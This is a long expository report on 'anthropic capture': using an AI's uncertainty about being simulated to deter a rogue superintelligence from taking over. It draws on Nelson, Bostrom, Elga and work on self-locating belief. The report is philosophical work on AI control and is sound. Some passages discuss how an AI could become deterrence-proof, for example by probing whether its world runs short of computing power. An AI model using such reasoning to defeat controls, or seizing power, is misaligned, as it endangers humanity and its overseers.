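# Anthropic capture: how simulators could influence agents who think they may be simulated

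## Anthropic capture: the idea and its parts

Anthropic capture is a way of influencing an agent through its doubt about whether it lives in a computer simulation. A controller runs simulations containing copies of the agent, and rewards or punishes the copies for what they do. The original agent lives outside any simulation, but it has the same memories as the copies and sees the same things. Since it cannot rule out being a copy, it may do what the controller wants in order to gain the reward or avoid the punishment, even if the controller never has any contact with it.

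In this report, the simulator is whoever runs the simulations, or whoever the agent expects to run them. The target is the agent whose decision the simulator wants to change. Base reality is the world that is not a simulation. For example, if a character in a video game plays a video game, base reality is the world of the person playing the outer game.

The term "anthropic capture" comes from anthropic reasoning, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence and position, and is unrelated to the company Anthropic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) to describe how an AI's doubts about whether it is simulated might keep it obedient to its makers. Bostrom also warns that a superintelligent AI might itself use simulations to influence people outside them. It might mistreat or reward simulated minds to blackmail those people, or create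 simulations to make them unsure whether they are in one themselves.

### Nelson's promise to a rogue AI

Rolf Nelson had worked out a version of the idea seven years earlier, in a message to SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI. He imagined that only two futures are possible. In one, people invent a friendly AI in 2040 and all is well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI in 2040 whose goal is to perform some calculation to 400 decimal places. It has absorbed the internet and invented self-replicating nanobots, and it is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, killing everyone as a side effect. Nelson also stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can change the odds of either future. He asked what a person in 2007 could still do to deter the rogue AI.

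His answer was a public and credible promise. If the friendly AI arrives, then around 2050 the person will ask it to build a copy of the hypothetical rogue AI, with the beliefs, goals and observations the rogue would have had, and to run the copy until it believes it is about to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, the person shuts it down before it can calculate C. If the copy relents, rewrites itself to be friendly and finds a harmless way to calculate C, the person lets it finish. If the rogue AI arrives instead, it will know about the promise from reading the internet, and it cannot be sure that it is not the copy.

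The choice of goal matters because a calculation carried out inside a simulation is still carried out. The person in 2050 therefore has something the AI wants.

Nelson saw that a human in 2007 is a poor judge of what would influence a superintelligence, so he proposed a second promise. He would ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise would have worked best, and then act as if he had made that one. He admitted that the friendly AI might decline to cooperate without saying so.

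Some invented figures show how much doubt the scheme requires. Suppose that in base reality the rogue AI has a 99% chance of finishing C if it takes the Earth, and a 90% chance if it spares humanity, because people may get in its way. Suppose also that a copy always finishes if it spares humanity and never finishes if it attacks. Write p for the probability, in the AI's own estimation, that it is the copy. Then:

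- attacking gives it a chance of 0.99 × (1 − p) of finishing C;
- sparing humanity gives it a chance of 0.90 × (1 − p) + p.

Sparing humanity is the better choice for the AI once p is above about 8%. If the AI thinks the person would let a well-behaved copy finish only half the time, the threshold rises to about 15%. If a copy's behavior didn't affect whether it finished, the AI would attack at any p below 100%.

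In his blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007), Nelson described the idea as a possible last line of defence. He thought it had only a small chance of working, but that the chance might still be worth taking given the stakes.

### Bostrom's unknown simulators

Bostrom discusses anthropic capture in a box of about a page and a half in his chapter on the control problem, the problem of getting a superintelligence to do what its builders want. One approach he reviews is to give the AI incentives. But legal or economic sanctions cannot restrain an AI that has become more powerful than everyone else, and the AI may not trust its human operators to deliver the rewards they promised. The box gives a reason why incentives might still work.

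A superintelligence in its early days uses only a small part of one planet's resources. A mature civilization spread over many star systems could run a great many simulations of such an AI using very little of its own resources. Bostrom argues that if a sizable share of these civilizations do so, an early AI should assign substantial probability to being simulated. Suppose it also believes that, in most simulated worlds matching its observations, AIs that cooperate with their creators get a reward and AIs that try to escape do not. Then it may cooperate, even if it is in base reality and could take over the world. Bostrom limits the claim to AIs with resource-satiable goals, meaning goals that modest resources can almost completely fulfil.

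In Bostrom's version, nobody promises the AI anything, so it has to work out what unknown simulators would reward. Its belief can restrain it even if there are no simulators. This version therefore takes less to set up than Nelson's, but it is much harder to steer, because Nelson's promise specifies which conduct earns the reward. Bostrom gives no argument that an AI left to guess would conclude that it should cooperate with humans, and he doesn't claim to. His passage is conditional throughout, and he introduces it as one of several esoteric considerations that might conceivably make incentives more workable than they first appear.

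Later writers have used the term more broadly. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* uses "classic anthropic capture" to refer to simulators who want to shape what an agent in base reality predicts. *Probable environment hacking* describes a similar worry, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and treats Nelson's scheme as a less general precedent. In this scenario, a distant superintelligence runs so many copies of an AI that a simulation becomes the most likely explanation of the AI's experiences. The superintelligence can then decide what else is likely to be true of the AI's surroundings. The method is the same as in Nelson's scheme, but it influences the AI's beliefs about the world as well as its hopes of reward.

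### The simulation argument, and why capture needs less

Bostrom's box relies on his 2003 argument that at least one of three things is true: (1) almost all civilizations at humanity's stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors; (2) almost all civilizations that become able to run them have almost no interest in doing so; or (3) people with experiences like ours almost certainly live in a simulation. Let f be the fraction of civilizations that reach this ability and use it, and let N be the average number of simulated histories that each of those runs. If each history, simulated or not, contains about the same number of people, the simulated share of all people is fN / (fN + 1). With f at one in a thousand and N at a million, that share is 99.9%. The share is low only if fN is small, as it would be if either of the first two possibilities were true.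 Bostrom did not claim to know which of the three holds.

Capture can work even if the third possibility is false. In the invented example above, a probability of 8% was enough, and a target unsure which of Bostrom's possibilities held could easily arrive at a higher one. A simulator only has to run, or seem likely to run, enough copies of one particular target, not fill the universe with simulated people. Besides, the target that matters most to Nelson and Bostrom is the one in base reality, because only there can it do the harm they want to prevent. The third possibility also wouldn't be enough for capture if it were true, since a target could be certain that it was simulated and still have no idea what its simulators wanted.

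### Four requirements

The step from "I may be a simulation" to "I had better behave" depends on four things:

1. The target gives some credence to being a simulation.
2. The simulator controls something that the target cares about.
3. The target's way of making decisions turns that credence and that stake into action.
4. The target expects the simulator to follow through, by rewarding the conduct it wants and withholding the reward from other conduct.

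Credence is degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who regards a coin as fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. The credence at issue here is largely a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. A hiker with a perfect map who does not know which of two identical huts she is in lacks only a self-locating belief. Philosophers had discussed deterrence through such beliefs before Nelson did. He reported in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) that Elga had already described a human villain in much the same position.

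Nelson also listed ways in which an AI could turn out to be deterrence-proof, and four of the six in *Things that could go wrong* concern credence. The AI might destroy the world before it considers that it may be simulated. Its reasoning might depart from sound probabilistic reasoning in a way that rules the idea out. Its programmers might be sure that their own world is real and build that in as an axiom. Or the AI might come out of an evolutionary process that favoured acting as if the world is real. Nelson calls all four irrational in the sense that AIs in this position would, on average, achieve their goals better if they accepted that they might be simulated. That holds if the simulations will exist whatever the AIs believe, but it is less obvious if simulators only simulate AIs that they expect to influence.

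Some goals may prevent any stake within a simulation from influencing the target. Nelson's example is an AI whose goals explicitly concern things "outside any simulation", so nothing a simulator does to a copy can help or hinder them. Michael Vassar, commenting on the same post, added that an AI might see a tiny chance of an infinite gain that is possible only if it is not in a simulation. It would then act as if it were not in one, however likely it thought it was.

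Another part of anthropic capture is the decision rule. The figures for Nelson's rogue AI relied on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5. Theories of rational choice disagree about which probabilities to use in this calculation, and three of these theories matter for capture.

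Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. If a gene gives people both a taste for chewing gum and a throat disease, and gum itself is harmless, a follower of CDT who likes gum will chew it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. On the simplest reading of the gum case, a follower of EDT doesn't chew, because chewing is a sign of having the gene. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that looked best before the agent learned which situation it is in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and pays £10,000 on heads, but only to people who would hand over £100 on tails. An updateless agent that sees tails hands over the £100, because that policy was a good bet before the toss.

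A target that follows causal decision theory can give in to a simulator just because it might be the copy, since the copy's act causes the reward. A target that follows evidential decision theory also treats its choice as evidence about what its copies choose. Nelson suspected that such an AI might respond by creating many simulated copies of itself, presumably so that any simulation it found itself in would probably be its own. An updateless target asks whether giving in is a good policy, and may decide that giving in only encourages simulators. Nelson also allowed that an AI might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when being manipulated would serve its other goals.

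Follow-through looks to me-free arithmetic like a detail, but in Nelson's scheme it is a serious weakness.

Once a friendly AI is in charge in 2050, the danger has passed. Running the copies would then use computing power without saving anyone, so the person who promised to run them would have to do it just to keep the promise. Vassar doubted that people could bind themselves in this way. Vassar also thought the AI might conclude, for reasons humans have not thought of, that it is more likely to be in some other kind of simulation, where friendliness is not the best course. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who corresponded with Nelson, suggested that a rogue AI might deliberately use as much computing power as it can to test whether its world runs short, and that the simulator might be unable either to supply the power or to fake the results.

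### How capture differs from deception

Anthropic capture differs from a simpler trick, in which developers fool an AI about the facts. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a proposal for such a trick that the two have heard from AI researchers. Developers would train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this a few times, hoping it would still suspect a simulation when it reached the real world.

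Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AI to see through this deception. Reality is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it holds far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its reactions are also hard to fake. If a superintelligence makes a clever trade on the stock market, a billion human trades may follow within a day, and developers cannot plausibly invent how a real market would respond to a mind smarter than theirs. These are strong objections when the deceivers are less capable than the AI.

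They have much less force against capture by a simulator that is at least as capable as the target. The copy runs every test the original runs, and the simulator shows it the same result. In the purest case, the target has not been deceived and has nothing left to find out about the world. It knows that there are one original and nine copies, where each of them is and what the simulator will do to each, but it still does not know which of the ten it is.

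Nelson's rogue AI is in a slightly different position, because it is also unsure which of the two futures came about, and that is an ordinary question of fact. A promise kept in one possible history is supposed to restrain an AI in another. So the AI has to judge how likely the friendly future was, as well as how many copies that future would contain.

A recent proposal is closer to instilling a belief than to either of these. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes "Simulation Theology", an engineered worldview for AI systems, and experiments to test whether it makes them less deceptive. It presents the worldview as a hypothesis to test and does not claim that the world is a simulation. As with the nested simulations, a capable enough AI could examine a belief held in place only by training and drop it, whereas capture in the strict sense has to survive that examination.

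Yudkowsky and Soares consider the stricter version in a footnote. They grant that a superintelligence might worry a little about simulators beyond the reach of its physics, but see no particular reason why such beings should care what it does to humans. The AI would have to weigh that remote possibility against the definite usefulness of the resources that humans control, and against equally remote possibilities on the other side, such as an alien who is upset if the AI does *not* kill the humans. This objection disputes that the AI should expect a reward for sparing people, and leaves its credence that it is simulated unchallenged. It is stronger against Bostrom's anonymous simulators than against Nelson's promise, which specifies the conduct to be rewarded. Soares has debated a later version of that promise with David Matolcsi, who thinks that humans could make one worth an AI's attention.

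## Being unsure which copy one is: Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga described an early case of influence through a copy in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, which he circulated in 2002 and published in 2004. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. A group called the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) informs him by letter that it has just made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the battlestation inside its laboratory. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the letter. The PDF will treat Dup well if he does what would amount to surrendering within ten minutes, and will torture him otherwise. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or misleading messages.

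Dup is a living person, not a program, but the argument would be the same if he were simulated. In that case, the PDF would be the simulator and Dr. Evil the target.

Elga considers two ways Dr. Evil might reason. After reading the letter, he might think that he and Dup are in the same state of mind, so he can't be sure which of them he is. If he is Dup and refuses, he faces torture, and his plans are not worth that risk, so he should surrender. Alternatively, he might have made up his mind before any letter arrived. He is certain that he is Dr. Evil. If the PDF makes a duplicate, the duplicate will be wrongly certain of the same thing, but Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates.

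Elga argues that only the first way of reasoning is correct. Most of his argument concerns what Dr. Evil should believe. Whether Dr. Evil should surrender, given that belief, also depends on what he values and which decision theory is correct.

### Why memory does not settle it

Elga starts with a simpler case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. O'Leary spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that the two wakings will feel exactly alike because by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first. Elga says that when O'Leary wakes at 1:00, he should be unsure whether it is 1:00 or 2:00.

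One objection is that O'Leary remembers no earlier waking and should trust his memory, so he should conclude that it is 1:00. Elga replies that people should trust their memories only when nothing else they believe undermines those memories. If you don't remember anyone tickling you in the last five minutes, you can normally conclude that nobody did, but not if you are sure you would have forgotten by now. Likewise, O'Leary can't conclude that it is 1:00, because at 2:00 he would also remember no earlier waking.

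Dr. Evil and Dup both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. Dr. Evil can still trust these memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life while doubting that he is the man who lived it. Elga compares him to someone who has received transplanted memories of another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be confident that somebody held the bear, but not that she did. Dr. Evil's trust in his memories assumes that the PDF can copy memories but can't invent them. If a simulator could invent a whole past, its target would have much less to rely on.

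### The indifference principle

Being unsure is compatible with thinking one answer much more likely than the other. To say how Dr. Evil should divide his credence, Elga uses the idea of a centred world. A possible world is a complete way for things to be. A centred world is a possible world w together with a particular individual i and a particular time t, written ⟨w, i, t⟩, and it describes one exact predicament that someone could be in. Elga calls two centred worlds similar if they meet both of these conditions:

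- they share the same possible world, so they differ at most in the individual or the time;
- the individuals, at those times, are in subjectively indistinguishable states, with the same apparent memories and with experiences that feel just the same.

The indifference principle is that similar centred worlds deserve equal credence. O'Leary should therefore give 50% credence each to the time being 1:00 and 2:00, and Dr. Evil should give 50% each to being Dr. Evil and being Dup.

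Elga rejects as absurd the stronger claim that all indistinguishable predicaments deserve equal credence, even when they are in different possible worlds. In some possible world, a brain in a vat has experiences that match yours exactly. The stronger claim would require you to think you are just as likely to be that brain as to be where you think you are. But some possible worlds are far more plausible than others, and a rule for assigning credence has to allow for that.

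Because of this condition, Dr. Evil can't use the principle to work out how likely it is that a duplicate exists. Suppose he suspected that the letter was a bluff. He could conclude only that, if there is a duplicate, he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original. Elga avoids this difficulty by making the PDF perfectly honest.

The blog post *Indifference*, a response to Elga's paper, calls the condition ad hoc and asks why sharing a world should matter more than sharing a city. An answer can draw on Elga's distinction between two kinds of sceptical hypothesis. If nothing existed except a single deluded brain, most of your beliefs about the world would be false, and Elga thinks you can reasonably give this hypothesis very little credence even without disproving it. But if you are already sure that the world contains a brain with experiences like yours, the hypothesis that you are that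 brain conflicts only with your beliefs about your place in the world, and Elga sees no reason for a bias against it.

He illustrates this with a story he credits to the philosopher Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats and notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of the brains are in exactly his state of mind, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many such brains, he should be confident that he is. Elga accepts this result, but the blog post treats results like it as a reason to reject the principle, since a sceptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building brains in vats.

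### The proof

Elga also offers a proof of the principle. He ties the question of who someone is to the result of a coin toss, which, unlike the question of identity, has a known chance. He does this in three thought experiments about a man called Al, who always knows the plan in advance.

In Duplication, researchers make a duplicate of Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and Al and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. In Toss & Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate Al whatever the result. The coin toss doesn't affect the duplication, so Al's opinion about who he is should be the same in both cases. So if he should be evenly divided between being Al and being the duplicate in Toss & Duplication, he should also be evenly divided in Duplication.

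When Al wakes there, he faces four possibilities: the coin landed heads or tails, and he is Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about what his credences should be:

1. His credence in heads is 10%.
2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, is 10%.
3. His credence in heads, given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, is 10%.

Claim 1 holds because Al knew the chance beforehand and has learned nothing about the result. Claim 2 holds because the duplication happens the same way whether the coin lands heads or tails, so he would learn nothing about the coin by finding out that he is Al. Elga considers claim 3 the controversial one.

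The rest is algebra. Write HA for Al's credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al, TD for his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate, and HD and TA for the other two. Then:

- claim 2 says that HA / (HA + TA) = 0.1;
- claim 3 says that HA / (HA + TD) = 0.1.

The two fractions are equal and have the same numerator, so their denominators are also equal, which means TA = TD. The two tails possibilities add to 90% by claim 1, so each is 45%. Substituting TA = 0.45 into claim 2 gives HA = 0.05. The two heads possibilities add to 10%, so HD is also 0.05.

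| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 50% | 50% |

Al should therefore think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. Any chance of heads other than 0 or 1 gives the same answer. In an appendix, Elga extends the argument to people who are also unsure about many other things. He takes two similar centred worlds at a time and asks what the person should believe given that one of the two is right. Under the principle, if there are nine copies of someone, each of the ten people should have a credence of 10% in being the original.

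To support claim 3, Elga introduces a third thought experiment, Coma. The researchers toss the coin and duplicate Al as before, but they wake only one of the two and put the other into a coma. They wake Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. This is exactly the information in claim 3, so the claim is right if whoever wakes should have a credence of 10% in heads.

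Elga adds a version for readers who might doubt that waking alone is equivalent to waking and then being told something. In this version, both men wake, and the researchers put one into a coma five minutes later. The man still awake after that has learned the information in claim 3 in the ordinary way. Elga then shortens the delay to thirty seconds and finally to zero, and argues that the right credence stays the same throughout.

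He gives the figure of 10% because Al knew the coin's chances when he went to sleep and has since "neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss outcome".

Elga also answers the objection that the man who wakes remembers being Al, and so should believe that he is Al and that the coin landed heads. He points out that whoever wakes would reach this conclusion by the same reasoning, however the coin landed. In a thousand runs of Coma, the coin would land tails about 900 times, and about 900 people would wake up wrongly convinced that they were Al. The philosopher Jim Pryor suggested to Elga the milder view that the set-up only partly undermines Al's memories, so his credence in heads should rise slightly above 10%. Elga rejects this view but gives no separate argument against it.

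### Is the proof circular?

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2022) that Elga's reasoning about Coma assumes what he wants to prove. They say that Al has both lost and gained relevant information. Before he slept, he was certain that he was Al, and now he isn't. He has also learned that his identity is perfectly correlated with the coin, so if he leans towards being Al, he should lean towards heads.

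Suppose that Al would give a credence of p to being Al on waking in Toss & Duplication. Azhar and colleagues use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, to work out what he should think on waking in Coma. With Elga's coin, his credence in heads becomes

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)).

This is 10%, the answer Elga gives, only if p is exactly 50%. If p is 60%, it is about 14%, which fits Pryor's milder view. If p is 90%, it is 50%, and if p is 99%, it is about 92%. If Al works backwards from Coma to find p, he gets whatever p he started with, and he can start with any of these values without being inconsistent.

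Al could learn something about a coin from facts about who he is, even though neither affected the other, because evidence can connect things that have no causal link. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, replace the two identities with winning and losing a lottery. Someone who learns that either the coin landed heads and she won, or it landed tails and she lost, should become almost certain of tails, even though she had no reason to connect the coin with the lottery before. Elga's argument therefore needs a further intuition that Al and his duplicate are "on equal footing" in a way that winning and losing are not. Jones and Müller take no position on whether the argument is convincing.

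Elga replied to Azhar and colleagues by email that he could avoid the circularity by treating claim 3 as an undefended premise, provided it has some appeal that doesn't come from already believing the principle. They agreed that the argument would not then be circular, but they don't find the claim independently appealing. This seems the right way to describe the disagreement. Given the other two claims, claim 3 is equivalent to an even split. That alone is not a fault, since the premises of any valid proof contain its conclusion in some form. But the proof will persuade only people who find a claim about the coin in Coma easier to believe than a claim about identity in Duplication.

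Bradley's *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007) gives a more general reason to accept the claim about Coma. He defends a "Relevance-Limiting Thesis": if only your beliefs about where, when or who you are change, and you were never uncertain about those changes beforehand, your credence in facts about the world should stay the same. Al's view of the coin should then stay the same when he stops being certain that he is Al.

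Elga can't easily rely on this support. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Elga holds that her credence in heads should be one third when she wakes. Bradley says it should remain one half, and counts Elga among those who reject his thesis. Elga could fall back on a narrower rule that covers Coma but not Sleeping Beauty, because in Coma exactly one person wakes however the coin lands. But that rule works only if it is irrelevant which of the two men wakes, and someone who doubts the principle has no reason to grant this.

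### Weatherson's objections

In *Should We Respond to Evil with Indifference?* (2005), Brian Weatherson had already attacked the reasoning about Coma on different grounds. Bradley reports and answers several of Weatherson's objections.

Weatherson's main objection uses the economist John Maynard Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty. A proposition is risky when we have good reason to give it a particular probability, as with a spin of a roulette wheel, and uncertain when we have no basis for a precise figure. Keynes's examples of uncertainty were a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. The coin toss was merely risky when Al went to sleep. But his identity may be uncertain, and waking in Coma links the coin's result to it. If the uncertainty spreads to the coin, Al should no longer have a credence of exactly 10% in heads.

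In Weatherson's example, Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to bet on in a race. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses, so for her the roll is risky and the race is uncertain. She then learns that Mack has won his bet. The number on the die must match the winning horse's number, so she should have the same attitude to "the die landed on 2" as to "horse 2 won". Weatherson thinks she should become uncertain about the die.

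Bradley thinks she should instead become more definite about the race. He changes the example to two horses and a coin that gives Mack a 99% chance of betting on horse 1. When Jane hears that Mack has won, she seems to have excellent evidence that horse 1 won, and it would be strange for her to stay as unsure as before. Weatherson told Bradley that he preferred an intermediate view, on which Jane's credence in horse 1 remains a range but moves higher. Bradley still finds this uncomfortable, since credence in a proposition that starts out uncertain could never become fully precise. His replies are persuasive about horses but less decisive about Al, because someone who doubts that there is any probability of being Al can also doubt that a coin supplies one.

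The practical difference may be small. If Dr. Evil's credence in being Dup is anywhere between 20% and 80%, every value in that range is well above the 8% that was enough in the invented figures for Nelson's rogue AI. Weatherson's objection prevents capture only if the target's range reaches down close to zero, or if the target ignores possibilities to which it can't give a precise probability.

Another objection is that Al and his duplicate may have different evidence even though neither can notice the difference. This could be so if, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds, a person's evidence is everything the person knows. It could also be so if, as John Campbell holds, the character of an experience depends partly on the object experienced, so that two prisoners in identical cells have different experiences. Weatherson argues that Al and his duplicate may then differ in what they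 should believe. Bradley replies that Elga claims only that their states are subjectively indistinguishable, and that people can go only on their internal state when working out what to believe. He admits that this won't convince anyone who holds the opposing view.

Weatherson also observes that Al will have stray thoughts on waking, perhaps about his girlfriend or his kidneys, and has no guarantee that these are unrelated to whether he is Al. Bradley answers that an exact duplicate in exact surroundings would have the same thoughts. That answer works for perfect copies, but a simulator whose copies were slightly inaccurate would give its target evidence about whether they are a copy.

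The objection about evidence is the more serious one for capture. The simulator already controls the copy, so it only needs the original to be unsure, and on Williamson's view the original may be entitled to confidence that it is the original. *Indifference* reaches a similar result by a different argument. It proposes that two possibilities deserve equal credence if they fit both your current evidence and your earlier beliefs equally well. Dr. Evil believed before the letter came that he was on the moon, so he "should be unimpressed". Dup, who has the same apparent history, would reason the same way and be wrong. Elga treats that as a sign of bad reasoning, but his opponents can reply that some thinkers are in worse positions than others.

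### What survives without the proof

Azhar and colleagues reject the proof but accept the principle. They find it reasonable for Al to think he is equally likely to be either man if he has no reason to favor one. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

Track records also support an even split, without relying on a coin toss. In a thousand runs of Duplication, a thousand originals and a thousand duplicates wake up. If they were all certain of being the original, half would be wrong. This argument assumes that each person should think of himself as a typical member of the group that wakes. Someone who starts out confident of being the original will not accept that assumption.

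Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further, arguing that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling. Part of her case draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which spreading probability evenly gives different answers depending on how the possibilities are divided. She also argues that, in practice, such credences just express a person's goals. If so, Dr. Evil's "50%" describes how far he is willing to act for Dup's benefit, and if he doesn't care about Dup, the PDF can't change it by reasoning with him. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026), for example, still uses the indifference principle to discuss Sleeping Beauty, but calls it somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates.

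If Elga's principle is only reasonable, and not compulsory as he wanted, a simulator can't assume that every rational target will reach 50% credence in being a copy. A target that starts out 99% confident of being the original breaks no rule of probability. Whether more copies help depends on how the target divides its credence. If it thinks it a hundred times as likely that it is the original as that it is any particular copy, ten copies bring its credence in being a copy to about 9%, and a hundred bring it to 50%. If it stays 99% confident of being the original however many copies there are, extra copies make no difference. Elga was uneasy that his principle might lead to a "brain race" between Dr. Evil and the PDF.

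Elga's case shows that a target that accepts the principle should give 50% probability to being the copy if it knows that one copy of it exists and that nothing in its own experience can distinguish the two. With more copies, the probability of being a copy should be higher. Bostrom's simulators can meet these conditions if they live elsewhere in the same universe as the AI and the AI is sure that they are there.

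Elga's indifference principle does not determine how the rogue AI in Nelson's scheme should divide its credence between being the original and being the copy, even if the AI is certain that the promise is sincere. The original and the copy belong to different possible futures, so they are not similar in Elga's sense.

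## How likely the target should think it is that it is simulated

Elga's principle applies only within one possible world, so a target such as Nelson's rogue AI also needs a rule for what it can infer about the world from its own existence.

### Two rules

Most of the debate concerns two rules that Bostrom sets out in *Anthropic Bias* (2002). Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. Haggstrom (2022) explains in *Another presumptuous philosopher* that a follower of SSA first estimates what the world is like, ignoring their own place in it. They then update that estimate on finding themselves in a particular body, place and time, as if they had been picked at random.

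The self-indication assumption (SIA) is that, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. In Bostrom's book, SIA is an addition to SSA. This report follows the reference page *Self-Indication Assumption* and uses the name for the two assumptions combined. On this usage, SIA gives each possible world extra weight in proportion to how many observers in your situation it contains.

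Bostrom compares the rules in a thought experiment called Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On tails, it creates one man with a black beard. On heads, it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Everyone knows the set-up, but the rooms are dark, so nobody can see his own beard.

A man who follows SSA gives tails a credence of 1/2 while the lights are off. When they come on and he sees that his beard is black, he raises this to 2/3, because a black beard was certain on tails but had only a 1/2 chance on heads. A man who follows SIA starts at 1/3, because the heads world contains twice as many men, and he raises this to 1/2 when he sees his black beard.

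### An unlikely simulator with many copies

The rules differ much more when one of the possible worlds contains a great many copies. Suppose that with probability q the world holds N simulated targets and no original, and that otherwise it holds one original and no simulations. All the targets have the same experiences.

Under SSA, with these targets as the reference class, the target's credence in being simulated is q, whatever N is. A random pick from the targets that exist would have these experiences in either world, so having them is no evidence about which world is actual. Under SIA, the world with simulations gets a weight of q × N and the other gets 1 − q, so the credence is

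qN / (qN + 1 − q).

With q at 1%, the two rules give these credences:

| Number of copies (N) | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.99% |

In the earlier figures for Nelson's rogue AI, sparing humanity became the better choice once the AI's credence that it was simulated reached about 8%. If q is 1%, the credence of a target that follows SSA in this way never reaches 8%, however many copies there are, but nine copies are enough for a target that follows SIA.

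Bostrom's anonymous simulators are a slightly different case, because the original AI exists whether or not anyone is simulating it elsewhere. His simulation argument uses a "bland indifference principle". As Birch formulates it in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, your credence in being simulated, given that a fraction x of observers are simulated, should be x. Suppose the target gives 1% credence to there being 1,000 copies alongside the original, and 99% to the original being alone. Under SSA, its credence in being simulated is then 1% × 1,000/1,001, which is just under 1%. More copies bring it closer to 1% but never above. Riley Harris makes the same point about people in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, writing that Bostrom's argument can only be as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber the rest. Under SIA, the target's credence is again about 91%.

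Running more simulations can therefore make up for an unlikely simulator if the target reasons as SIA recommends, or in a similar way, as some versions of SSA do. Suppose each of the two possible worlds in the example contains ten billion humans, and the target counts them as members of its reference class. A random observer is then about a thousand times as likely to be a target in the world with the simulations as in the other one. When the target takes into account that it is a target and not a human, its credence in being simulated rises from 1% to about 91%. It is unclear whether an AI should count humans in its reference class. Bostrom lists "superintelligent computers" among the borderline cases.

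Numbers also matter under SSA if both outcomes are real. In an example Bostrom takes from the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because both groups exist and 5,000 of the 5,003 recipients are in the later group.

The same would be true if a quantum event decided between the two futures and both happened, in different branches of a multiverse. If the branches with simulations have 1% of the total weight and hold 1,000 copies each, and the target multiplies weight by number of copies, its credence that it is simulated reaches 91% without SIA. This works only if the 1% is those branches' actual share of the weight. If it instead reflects the target's ignorance of a fact that is the same in every branch, the credence stays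 at 1% under SSA.

A simulator might also try to impress a target by running simulations where the target can see them. These are at most evidence about what someone outside the target's world might do, since the target knows that it isn't inside any simulation on a computer in front of it. In *Simulation Expectation*, Thomas (2024) rejects the common idea that finding many simulations, or running them ourselves, must make it more likely that we are in one, though he argues on other grounds that we are much more likely to be simulated than not.

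### What each rule costs

SIA has consequences that many people find absurd. In Bostrom's best-known example, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything down to two. The first implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the second implies that it contains a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the second theory is about a trillion times as likely to be true. SIA implies that the philosopher is right. It also makes it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, provided that this had some initial chance of being true.

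A target that follows SIA is in the philosopher's position, because the number of copies alone can make it almost certain of something it had almost no reason to believe. If it gives a simulator a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing, but thinks that such a simulator would run a quadrillion copies of it, its credence in being one of those copies is 99.9%.

Bostrom also has a more principled objection to SIA. He thinks you should treat yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, because you could never have discovered that you didn't exist. SIA would make sense if someone had picked you from all the possible observers and then checked whether you existed, because then the answer could have been no.

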